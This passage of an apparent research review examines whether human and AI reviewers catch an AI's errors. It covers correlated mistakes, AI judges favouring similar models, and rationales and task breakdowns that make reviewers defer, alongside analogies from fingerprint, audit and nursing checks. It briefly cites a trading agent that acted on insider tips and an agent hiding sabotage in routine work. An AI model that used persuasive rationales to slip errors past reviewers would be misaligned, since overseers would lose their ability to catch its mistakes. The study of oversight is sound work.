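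People had less to contribute in an earlier study by some of the same researchers, mainly because they were less accurate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,886 questions and GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model. People scored 49.9% on the test questions and the AI scored 68.9%. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions. If their errors had been independent of the AI's, that figure would have been about 15.5%. The same calculation gives 21.7% for Shi and colleagues' committees. In both studies, people were right where the AI was wrong a little under 60% as often as independent reviewers of the same accuracy would have been.

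Some differences between people and models follow a recognisable pattern. Xu and colleagues found that people were good at noticing manipulation in conversations, while the AI was better at detecting technical threats. In records of AI agents at work, people spotted warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, and the AI caught sabotage hidden in routine operations. In Shi and colleagues' robot tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. But Sonnet also accepted 15 safe requests that people refused, while people accepted only one that Sonnet refused.

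These patterns may not hold from one set of tasks to the next. Shi and colleagues turned Xu and colleagues' findings into rules for sending each question to either a person or an AI. On average, the rules did no better than using people alone or the AI alone.

People's corrections are also harder to use than to count. When only one of the committee and Sonnet was right, it was the committee just 45% of the time, so a manager who always sided with the committee would have been less accurate than one who always sided with Sonnet. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and pairing, choosing between the human and AI answers by how confident each party seemed. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better party alone.

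Training can also lead an AI to make some of the same errors as its overseers. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), a paper on how companies screen new ideas, points out that a model trained on a panel's past decisions to pass or fail ideas inherits the panel's biases. If members of that panel then review the model's output, they will tend to approve the errors it learned from them, even if nobody has taught them how it works.

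### Errors that AI models share

A second AI is the obvious alternative to a human reviewer. It also gives an idea of what a human reviewer might become after learning to judge as the AI does.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency:

**k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

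Agreement here means that both parties are right or both are wrong. The correction for chance matters because accurate parties often agree even if their errors are independent. For example, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of questions. In Shi and colleagues' data, the committee and Sonnet agreed on 71.8% of questions, and chance would produce 53.8%, so k is about 0.39.

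Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores how confident each model was. Goel and colleagues therefore devised a measure called CAPA. For each multiple-choice question, it uses the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from the probabilities it assigns to the options. It then corrects for chance in the same way as error consistency.

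Researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The study covers only models released by early 2025, but it suggests that replacing human reviewers with ever better AI reviewers could increase the overlap between the reviewers' mistakes and those of the AI they review.

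Goel and colleagues also had models mark each other's answers. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). Opponents of teaching expect human reviewers who have adopted an AI's method to show the same bias.

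Choosing a reviewer from a different family of models sounds like an easy remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it with fifteen models that judged whether claims were true. If the two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

**share of false claims that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))**

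This is the formula for joint failure again, with the covariance written in terms of the correlation. The researchers read each model's verdict both from its answer and from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the numbers inside the model. With one kind of probe, the correlation averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was almost the same, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another kind of probe, the correlation was again lower across families, but the share was slightly higher, at 8.9% across families and 8.4% within them.

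The correlation term accounted for only about half of the shared errors. The rest depended on how often each model was wrong, and using models from different families didn't reduce that.

Gorbett and colleagues also devised a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They show both models a pair of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false one, the method can't distinguish their shared error from agreement on the truth. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers, depending on the type of claim.

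### Seeing the AI's answers and reasons

Shi and colleagues also asked people to answer the same questions with help from an AI. In one version, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. Raters couldn't see how confident Sonnet was in each answer. In the other, Gemini broke the task into smaller questions and answered the ones it was confident about. Raters could edit Gemini's answers, and they answered the remaining questions themselves.

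| Help | Compared with | Committee accuracy overall | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Change where the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers with rationales | Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Breakdown of the task | Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely moved, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. These figures imply that the correlation between the committee's errors and the model's rose from about 0.39 to 0.62 with the candidate answers, and from about 0.41 to 0.68 with the breakdown. With help, people's errors overlapped with the model's about as much as Sonnet's errors overlapped with Gemini's.

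Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons don't establish cause. They ran each condition as a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random. Some groups were also small. Only 11 people judged the robot tasks without help, while 43 judged them with the breakdown, so a few unusually careful people could have changed the results.

The accuracy figures also compare people with the model's standalone answers, which weren't always the advice people saw. On two collections, the standalone models could search the web but the assistants couldn't. On one of these collections, a set of factual questions called FACTS, candidate answers lowered people's accuracy by 26.3 points. Some of that fall probably came from poor advice on questions that the standalone model got right.

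One example shows how the help could mislead people. A trading agent bought shares after several insider tips, then told its manager about the tips and said it had taken them into account without acting on them directly. The official answer was that this message was not deceptive, because the agent had disclosed the tips. All three people who worked without help agreed. Three others saw Sonnet's arguments for both answers, with a stronger case for deception, and all three answered that the message was deceptive. They were less confident than the people who had worked alone, so they seem to have doubted the argument but followed it anyway.

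In another example, raters had to choose the better of two replies to a user worried about how streaming had changed an art form. Three people working alone all picked the reply that dealt with the user's specific point, which was the official answer. Three others worked through Gemini's breakdown, a series of smaller questions that it had already answered, such as which reply was more empathetic. Its answers favoured the other reply, and all three people chose it, even though they spent longer on the task than most of those working alone (57 to 347 seconds, compared with 27 to 80).

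### Why accuracy can rise without more corrections

Xu and colleagues tried similar help on questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. People saw its two most likely answers with brief explanations. On the 122 test questions, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, a lead of less than one question over the AI's own 37.7%.

The AI was right on about 46 of those questions and wrong on about 76. People improved by 17.4 points on the first group and 5.3 points on the second, and the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. About two-thirds of the overall improvement came from questions the AI had answered correctly. The help improved people's answers overall, but there was no clear evidence that it made them better at catching the AI's errors.

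Unlike Shi and colleagues' raters, these people didn't become less accurate when the AI was wrong. Their unaided accuracy on these questions was so low that they had few right answers to lose. When the model was unsure, its second answer may also have been right fairly often, although Xu and colleagues noticed that people tended to fixate on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

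### Evidence, reasoning and verdicts

An AI can give a reviewer the material it found, its argument and its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) separated these in experiments at Google DeepMind, reported in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Raters judged whether AI-written sentences were accurate. For each sentence, an AI assistant had already searched the web, picked out quotations, assessed each factual claim and given a verdict.

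Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of raters was right 71.3% of the time. Accepting the AI's confident verdicts and using the raters' majority vote for the rest brought overall accuracy to 89.3%. Using the AI's confidence to choose between its verdict and the raters' vote therefore worked on this task, though choosing by confidence failed on average across Shi and colleagues' more varied tasks.

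The researchers then gave nine groups of raters different parts of the assistant's output and compared them with a tenth group that had no help. Each group had about 70 people. On the 280 hard sentences, the results depended on what people saw:

| What raters saw | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
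| Search results and quotations | Better (71.3% → 79.3%) | No significant change (61.5% → 64.0%) |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning | Better | No significant change |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | Better (86% accuracy) | Significantly worse |
| Verdict alone | Better | No significant change |
| Two opposing arguments with verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Raters' overall accuracy improved significantly only when they saw the search results and quotations together. The quotations let them check a claim and reach their own verdict. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made raters more accurate still when the AI was right, but less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong, even though the interface had warned them that the assistant might be mistaken.

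Showing raters the AI's reasoning alone did no significant harm, which is mildly encouraging for people who want overseers to follow an AI's steps. But the groups were small enough that a moderate effect could have gone undetected. Even quotations leave some room for shared errors, because the AI chose them. If the AI overlooked the source that disproved a claim, a rater who relied on its selection could miss that source too.

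The benefit of quotations also disappeared with practice. In a later round, the unaided accuracy of people from the same pool had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the whole set. Quotations no longer helped them significantly on the hard sentences, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made them do worse. Help that suits beginners may therefore harm skilled reviewers, much as the marks on X-rays harmed the best readers most.

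*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), an experiment led from Harvard Business School, studied people screening real early-stage innovations. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 community screeners judged 48 entries to a global health competition. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and some also saw its rationale.

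According to the summary of the team's 2026 results in *Innovating with Generative AI*, people made better decisions with the AI's recommendations alone than they did unaided. When the same recommendations came with rationales, people followed them more often, but their decisions were no better than unaided ones. The paper suggests leaving rationales out when people screen ideas.

The rationales had the most influence when the AI recommended rejection. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that people who read the rationales rejected more entries that an independent expert panel would have put through. Wright quotes the researchers' explanation that the rationales worked by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

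This result needs some caution because the expert panel set the standard for a good decision, and nobody could know which rejected ideas would have succeeded. An earlier version of the research also found that people with either kind of help did better than unaided screeners. That finding doesn't quite match Jain and colleagues' study, where seeing a verdict alone didn't significantly improve raters' overall accuracy. Still, both experiments suggest that adding reasons to a verdict can make people less likely to reject it when it is wrong.

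### Deferring to an answer or adopting a way of judging

In all these experiments, people could see the AI's output when they judged. The researchers didn't then remove it and look for the AI's errors in the same people's later work, as Vicente and Matute did with tissue samples. So the results mostly show that people deferred to an answer or argument on a particular case, not that their own way of judging changed.

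Deference to a known verdict can't explain everything, though. Shi and colleagues didn't show raters how Sonnet ranked its candidate answers. Yet when the answer it ranked first was wrong and another candidate was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in the deception tasks and 16% of the time when choosing between replies. The rationales may have persuaded them or revealed which answer Sonnet ranked first. These may also have been questions where the wrong answer looked better to everyone.

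The breakdowns come closest to sharing a procedure, because people work through steps that the AI has chosen. Xu and colleagues' version helped with some factual questions and long texts, but not with any of the three collections about deception. The AI divided the topic of the conversation into smaller questions and left out the purpose of the review. For a conversation about gardening, it wrote questions about gardening advice but none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the model state the overall aim and explain why each smaller question mattered, but their raters still corrected fewer of its errors.

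A person who answers the AI's questions on one task may go back to their own questions on the next. These studies can't show whether months of such work would change the questions a reviewer thinks to ask. The difference matters when choosing a remedy. Hiding the AI's verdict, or having people judge before they see it, should reduce deference. It would do much less for a code reviewer who has come to rely on the cleaning function as a sign of safety, because that reviewer will look for the function whether or not the verdict is on the screen.

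## What professions with second checkers show about shared procedures

Fingerprint examiners, auditors, nurses and nuclear plant operators relied on second checks long before anyone reviewed an AI's work. Their checkers can repeat a colleague's mistake because they know the colleague's answer or use the same method. Engineers have done the most to estimate how much this kind of overlap weakens a second check.

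### Common-cause failure

A plant may have two pumps where it needs only one. If each fails 1% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both will fail together 0.01% of the time. But both may run on the same electricity supply, or one technician may have assembled both from a faulty instruction sheet. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single cause defeats several safeguards at once.

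The simplest way to allow for this is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share of each safeguard's failures, β, comes from causes that disable all the safeguards together, and that the rest are independent. If q is the probability that one safeguard fails, then for two safeguards:

**P(both fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²**

If q is 1% and a tenth of each pump's failures have a common cause, the first term is 0.1% and the second is about 0.008%. Both pumps then fail about 0.11% of the time, eleven times as often as independent pumps would, and common causes account for more than nine-tenths of these joint failures.

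A third pump would hardly help. Three independent pumps would all fail together once in a million times, but in this model the common cause disables the third pump too, so the chance that all three fail stays at about 0.1%. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for engineering software, explains that the model assumes every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs. That assumption would fit a course that taught ten reviewers the same wrong rule, since all ten would then miss the same errors.

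A common cause often disables only some of the safeguards. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that risk studies of American nuclear plants mostly use more detailed models, which estimate separately how often two, three or more components fail together. The beta-factor model remains common elsewhere. According to the textbook *Risk Assessment*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 suggests it for safety systems.

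To find common causes, engineers ask what the safeguards share. They compare design, hardware, function, installation, maintenance and surroundings, and group components that are alike in these ways. Two temperature sensors might have separate wiring and power but the same maintenance procedure. If that procedure gives the wrong setting, a technician who follows it carefully will set both sensors wrongly. Analysts treat training similarly when they estimate human error. If training is poor, they raise the probability of every mistake it could affect.

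### How much one person's failure affects the next

For people, the best-known figures come from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983). The handbook has five levels of dependence between one person's failure and the next. An analyst picks a level by considering how closely two tasks are related and how near they are in place and time. All five levels fit one formula:

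**P(second fails, given that the first failed) = a + (1 − a)k**

Here k is the probability that the second person fails when working independently, and a is the degree of dependence, which plays much the same part as β. The table applies the formula to a very good checker, who misses 1% of errors when working alone, and to a weaker one, who misses 30%:

| Dependence | a | Good checker misses | Weaker checker misses |
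|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 1.0% | 30.0% |
| Low | 5% | 6.0% | 33.5% |
| Moderate | 14.3% | 15.1% | 40.0% |
| High | 50% | 50.5% | 65.0% |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If a good checker misses 1% of comparable planted errors and a weaker one misses 30%, the good checker's coincident-failure ratio is about 6 at low dependence, 15 at moderate and 50 at high. The weaker checker's is about 1.1, 1.3 and 2.2. Dependence therefore wastes much more of the good checker's skill. Even a checker who never missed an error when working alone would miss 5% of a colleague's errors at low dependence.

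These precise-looking figures rest on judgment. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) points out that Swain and Guttmann documented no technical basis for them. Swain and Guttmann recommended in the handbook that the figures be revised once data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

Yang and Park tried to replace the assumed values with measured ones. They used records of students starting up a simulated nuclear reactor, and for each pair of actions they counted how many students failed the first action and how many failed both. Their eight published estimates of a range from 20% to 100%. In two pairs, every student who failed the first action also failed the second, but only one student failed the first action in one pair and two in the other. All eight pairs had at least one student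 who failed both actions, so the estimates may overstate how strong dependence usually is.

Dependence tended to be lower when the two actions were of different types or used different parts of the display, which fits the idea that variety protects people from repeating mistakes. However, dependence was higher when the actions required different kinds of thinking, perhaps because the students diagnosed a problem and then acted on the diagnosis. Each student also performed both actions, so the experiment didn't measure how a second person checks the first. The handbook's levels are useful for seeing what dependence could do, but an organisation can't use them to determine how dependent its own reviewers are.

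### The Brandon Mayfield case

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked other countries for help through Interpol. An FBI examiner matched the print to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the match, and the head of the unit reviewed it and agreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield in May, and a court-appointed expert also agreed with the match. On the day the expert testified, when Mayfield had been in custody for two weeks, the FBI learned that Spanish police had traced the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud.

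*Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes*, by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, gives the fullest account of how four experienced examiners made the same mistake. It found first that Mayfield's and Daoud's prints were remarkably alike. Examiners look for "points", places where a ridge in the skin ends or splits. The FBI had used fifteen points to identify Mayfield, and other FBI examiners used ten of the same points in identifying Daoud.

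This resemblance came partly from the way the FBI searched. Its computer had searched the prints of millions of people for the ones most like the print on the bag. Such a search finds the right person if their prints are on file, but it also finds the wrong people whose prints are most likely to fool an examiner. A fingerprint expert who had spent 14 years on a board that investigated mistakes told the Office of the Inspector General of 25 to 30 false identifications, all but one of which began with a computer search.

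So some of the agreement came from the case itself, which would have been hard for any examiner. The procedure added to the danger. Examiners were supposed to analyse the print from the crime scene, compare it with a known print, reach a conclusion, and then have a colleague verify it. But the rules let them reinterpret the crime-scene print after seeing the known one.

Before seeing Mayfield's print, the first examiner marked seven points on the print from the bag. The examiner then changed the type or position of five of them to fit Mayfield's print better. Four of those five had been right the first time. The final match also included five points that corresponded to nothing on Daoud's finger. The Office of the Inspector General called this "circular reasoning", because the examiner was using Mayfield's print to decide what the print from the bag showed.

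Another rule should have prevented the error. A single difference that an examiner can't explain rules out a match, and the upper left part of the print looked nothing like Mayfield's. The FBI examiners decided that this part came from a separate touch, perhaps by somebody else. The court's expert was at first unsure whether it belonged to the same finger, then failed to find its details in Mayfield's prints and concluded that it might come from another finger or another person. The examiners and the expert all assumed the match was correct and used it to dismiss the evidence against it.

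It is harder to tell how much the first examiner's verdict influenced the later examiners. A panel of outside experts brought in by the FBI thought that knowing this verdict had "tainted" the later examinations. The Office of the Inspector General found too little evidence to conclude this about the official verification. The verifier had left no notes and declined an interview, but had waited to see the original inked prints before deciding, which doesn't suggest a careless check. The head of the unit, though, admitted that high regard for the two colleagues had biased the later review. Since taking over in 2001, the unit head had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, though the unit had completed thousands of identifications. This may be because the first examiners were very careful or because verifiers rarely objected.

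The Office of the Inspector General thought it significant that the court's expert made the same error, since the expert had no reason to fear contradicting an FBI colleague. But that shows only that the expert was organisationally independent. The expert knew the FBI's verdict and later described the point at which "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". According to the Office's fuller report on the case, the expert was also one of three the FBI laboratory had recommended to Mayfield's lawyers.

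In April, the Spanish police told the FBI that their own comparison with Mayfield's prints was negative, and the head of the FBI unit flew to Madrid to explain the match. The FBI had relied partly on very fine details, such as pores and the edges of ridges, which the Spanish examiners hadn't used. None of those details later matched Daoud's prints. After hearing the FBI's case, three Spanish teams examined the prints again. They found seven similarities to Mayfield's prints but also differences they couldn't reconcile, and they still rejected the match.

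These examiners knew the FBI's verdict and had heard the arguments for it, so knowing a verdict doesn't always lead people to adopt it. Their different way of judging probably helped them disagree, but they had already expressed doubts and may have found it easier to stand by them. The FBI's own procedure, strictly applied, should also have ruled Mayfield out.

A different standard might not have prevented the FBI's error. The FBI left the decision to the examiner's overall judgment, while some examiners want a fixed minimum number of matching points, often twelve. The first examiner had counted fifteen. The Office of the Inspector General concluded that the examiners' errors would have produced the wrong result under either standard. A second method gives little protection if it starts from observations that the first has already distorted.

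The case therefore gives good evidence that a shared way of working did harm, and some evidence that knowing the first verdict did too. The FBI has since tried to address both. In *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reported that examiners must now finish and record their analysis of a crime-scene print before seeing any known print. The FBI also introduced a procedure in which verifiers work without knowing the earlier conclusion.

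### Fingerprint examiners working separately

Ulery and colleagues (2011) measured how often fingerprint examiners make the same mistakes when they can't see each other's answers. They had 169 examiners each compare about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. Five examiners declared false matches, and the false-match rate was 0.1%. No two examiners declared the same false match, so a second examiner working separately would have caught every one.

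This is a strong result by the handbook's standards. On average, about 23 examiners saw each pair. At high dependence, about half of the other 22 would have repeated a false match, and even at low dependence about one would have, but none did. However, some may have judged a print too poor to compare, and there were too few false matches to rule out a little dependence.

The examiners shared a profession and a general procedure, so sharing these is clearly not enough to make people repeat each other's false matches. A follow-up suggests that the errors were more likely slips, which a colleague with identical training can catch, than results of a faulty procedure. When examiners saw some of the same pairs again, they repeated none of the four false matches. If a faulty procedure had caused the errors, the same people should have tended to make them again.

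By contrast, 85% of the examiners in the original test wrongly ruled out at least one true match, and the error rate for missed matches was 7.5%. A second examiner would have caught most of these errors, but not all. In the follow-up, examiners repeated 30% of their own missed matches. Some prints were probably hard for everyone to match, and some examiners may have habitually ruled people out too readily. The same two examiners can therefore be almost independent for one kind of error and much less so for another.

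Knowing the first answer could explain why the examiners in the Mayfield case made the same mistake and these examiners didn't. But the prints in that case were unusually easy to confuse, and the pool of 744 pairs may have included none like them. A fair test would give the same very similar prints to examiners who knew an earlier verdict and to others who didn't.

### Auditors and the company's own model

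Company accounts include estimates, such as what a subsidiary is worth. Managers usually produce these with a model, and outside auditors decide whether the result is reasonable. Auditors may test the managers' model, make their own estimate, or look at what happened after the date of the accounts.

Suppose managers expect a subsidiary to bring in €10 million next year and 5% more each year after that. They discount future income at 8% a year, because money later is worth less than money now. A standard formula divides next year's income by the gap between the two rates:

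**value = €10 million / (8% − 5%) = €333 million**

An auditor who tests this model can check the arithmetic, trace the €10 million to a budget, and confirm that income has recently grown by 5% a year. An auditor who starts from scratch may notice that the subsidiary's main patent is about to expire and expect growth of 2%. The same formula then gives €167 million.

Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015), in *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, interviewed experienced auditors about how they audit complex estimates. The auditors mostly tested management's model and seldom made their own estimates. They tended to verify the model piece by piece without considering whether the whole estimate made sense, so they could overlook evidence from elsewhere in the audit that contradicted the estimate.

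This looks mainly like harm from a shared method. Management's model determined which questions the auditors asked, much as the AI's breakdown did for people who reviewed a conversation about gardening. But the auditors also knew the figure management wanted to report, and interviews can't measure how many errors each approach would catch. Even a separate estimate can share assumptions with management's. An auditor who builds a new model but uses the same 5% growth rate will get €333 million again.

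A related experiment by Griffith, Hammersley, Kadous and Young, also published in 2015, gives more support to the idea that a reviewer can follow one method and judge by another. The researchers put some auditors in a more deliberative frame of mind. These auditors were better at recognising an unreasonable estimate because they made more use of contradictory evidence from other parts of the audit. They examined the same estimate as the other auditors but were less confined by management's presentation of it.

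### Double-checking medicines

In many hospitals, a second nurse must check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription and only then compares answers. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that could influence the second, for example by holding up a syringe and asking the second nurse to confirm that it contains 5 millilitres.

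Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses:

| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

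When nurses completed the required check, the odds of an error were 11% lower, but the difference was not statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher). Since almost all the checks were primed, this suggests that a primed check adds little. There were too few independent checks, only 36, to show that they work better.

Priming may not be the whole explanation. For the other 1,577 doses, a double-check was optional, and nurses chose to do one about a quarter of the time. When they did, the odds of an error were 29% lower, a significant difference. Nurses may pay more attention to a check they have chosen than to one they are required to do hundreds of times. But Westbrook and colleagues didn't assign the checks at random, so the doses nurses chose to check may have differed in kind from those they didn't.

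The main concern about these checks is whether the second nurse knows the first nurse's answer, because the procedure is much the same either way. The nurse confirms that the right patient is getting the right medicine in the right amount. A nurse who doesn't know the first answer should catch a misplaced decimal point that a nurse who knows it might accept. But if the prescription is wrong, two nurses can work from it separately, do the arithmetic correctly, and agree on the wrong dose. A pharmacist who compares the prescription with the child's weight and diagnosis has a better chance of catching that error, even after hearing that both nurses approved it.

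## When is a more skilled but less independent reviewer better?

Organisations want independent reviewers so that fewer of the AI's errors get through. A reviewer who decides by tossing a coin is perfectly independent but lets half of the errors through. A course that makes reviewers more skilled could therefore be worthwhile even if it also makes them less independent.

### The break-even point

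If we call a reviewer's miss rate on comparable planted errors the general miss rate, the definition of the coincident-failure ratio gives:

**miss rate on the AI's errors = general miss rate × coincident-failure ratio**

An organisation should try to keep the share of the AI's errors that get through small. This share is the reviewer's miss rate on planted errors multiplied by the ratio. Suppose a reviewer misses 40% of planted errors and has a ratio of 1.2, so 48% of the AI's errors get through. If a course cuts the miss rate on planted errors to 25%, fewer of the AI's errors get through only if the ratio stays below 1.92 (48% divided by 25%).

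| Ratio after the course | AI's errors missed | Change from 48% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 30% | 18 points lower |
| 1.6 | 40% | 8 points lower |
| 1.92 | 48% | None |
| 2.5 | 62.5% | 14.5 points higher |

A manager who tested the reviewer only with planted errors would see the miss rate fall from 40% to 25% in every row. If the course were less effective, a smaller loss of independence would be enough to make it harmful. For example, if it cut the general miss rate only to 36%, it would do harm once the ratio rose above 1.33.

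A higher ratio doesn't always mean a worse reviewer. If a course cut the general miss rate from 40% to 10% and the miss rate on the AI's errors from 48% to 30%, the ratio would rise from 1.2 to 3, but the reviewer would catch more errors of both kinds. The maximum possible ratio is also higher for skilled reviewers. A reviewer can miss at most 100% of the AI's errors, so the ratio can't exceed 2.5 for someone who misses 40% of planted errors, but it can reach 10 for someone who misses 10%.

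With Vicente and Matute's tissue samples, the loss of independence would have far outweighed the gain in skill. As reviewers, people who had used the AI would have missed fewer planted errors than people who hadn't. They would have broken even at a ratio of about 7, but their ratio would have been more than 20.

### False alarms

Reviewers can also do harm by rejecting correct work. Suppose the AI handles a thousand cases and makes 100 errors. A course that leaves the reviewer with a ratio of 1.6 lets them catch 60 of those errors instead of 52. But if it also makes them more suspicious, so that they reject 10% of the 900 correct outputs instead of 5%, they raise 45 more false alarms. The course is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than 5.6 times as much harm as a false alarm. If the AI made only ten errors in a thousand cases, a missed error would have to do about 62 times as much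 harm.

Teaching could also reduce false alarms. A chess player who understood why AlphaZero moved its bishop by an indirect route wouldn't reject the move as a waste of time. But a reviewer who has only become more willing to agree with the AI will also raise fewer false alarms, while missing more of its errors. An organisation has to count missed errors as well as false alarms to tell the difference.

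### Does diversity beat ability?

An organisation with several reviewers may have to choose between the most able people and the most varied group. The best-known argument for variety comes from Hong and Page (2004), whose paper *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* simulates people looking for the highest value on a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A solver has three step sizes, such as 1, 4 and 11. It tries them in turn, moves whenever a step leads to a higher value, and stops when none does. In a group, each solver starts where the last one stopped.

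In one typical run, the ten best solvers averaged 87.1 alone, and ten random solvers averaged 85.6. In groups, the ten best reached 93.2 and the random ten reached 94.7. The best solvers had similar step sizes, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem about a pool of solvers, using these assumptions:

- Solvers agree on how good each solution is, and never move to a worse one.
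- No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
- Whenever a solution isn't the best, someone in the pool can move on from it.
- One solver has a higher average score than any other.

Under these conditions, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N, with N > N₁, such that N₁ randomly picked solvers do better together than the N₁ individually best solvers from a random group of N.

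Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example that meets the assumptions. The table shows where each of three solvers ends up from each starting point:

| Start | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

Averaged over the four starting points, Solver 1 scores 0.75 and the other two score about 0.69 each. Ten copies of Solver 1 still score 0.75, because they all get stuck at b. Solvers 2 and 3 together can get from a to b to c, which gives them 0.81. All three together always reach d.

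The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is false as stated. The theorem must also assume that every solution has a different value, since otherwise a solver could move to another solution that is no better. Thompson thought the corrected theorem was trivial, because its assumptions guarantee that the whole pool together always succeeds and that copies of the best solver sometimes fail.

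Thompson showed how much the proof depends on copies by imagining six solvers chosen by rolling a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six. In 10,000 rolls, the best solver will come up far more than fifty times, so the "best fifty" will all be copies of that solver. Employers don't choose staff from a pool that contains many copies of each candidate.

Thompson also argued that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, not diversity. Groups with the greatest possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

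Kuehn's *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) replied that Thompson's mathematical criticisms were wrong, misleading or irrelevant to whether the theorem holds, but considered the point about randomness valuable. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) answered that point with new simulations. Hong and Page's measure treats the same three step sizes in a different order as completely different. Grim and colleagues instead built groups that covered as many step sizes as possible, and these groups beat the random ones. The advantage seems to come from having more methods to try.

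Grim and colleagues also found that groups of the best solvers can slightly outperform random groups when some solvers do consistently well across problems. This doesn't happen on Hong and Page's random circles, where a solver that does well on one problem is no more likely to do well on the next, so the "best" solvers are just the luckiest. It did happen when neighbouring points had similar values. In one such setting, groups of the best solvers averaged 0.760 and random groups 0.756. But in another setting where the best had been ahead, raising the largest step size from 12 to 24 put the random groups ahead again.

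Other critics doubt that the models can show whether diversity or ability matters more. Romaniega builds a version without clones in which ability beats diversity. Reijula and Kuorikoski conclude in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (2022) that the models don't provide reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability.

The most troublesome assumption for oversight is that everyone can recognise a better solution, because reviewers fail when they mistake a bad answer for a good one. If a whole panel wrongly thinks a cleaning function makes code safe, passing the code around won't help. But the simulation suggests that a firm that hires the ten top scorers on one test may get ten people who solve it the same way and share the same blind spots.

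### Averaging estimates

Some reviewers give a number instead of a verdict, such as what a company is worth. For averages of such estimates, Page (2016), in *Diversity Bonuses*, gives an exact formula:

**(group's error)² = average individual squared error − spread**

The spread is the average squared difference between the individual estimates and the group's average. The formula holds because each person's error is the group's error plus the difference between that person's estimate and the group's average. When we square these errors and average them, the cross terms vanish because differences from an average add up to zero. The average individual squared error is therefore the group's squared error plus the spread.

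Suppose a company is worth €100 million. An AI puts it at €120 million, and a reviewer at €90 million. The reviewer then learns the AI's method and changes the estimate to €109 million:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI's estimate | 120 | 120 |
| Reviewer's estimate | 90 | 109 |
| Average of the two | 105 | 114.5 |
| Average individual squared error | 250 | 240.5 |
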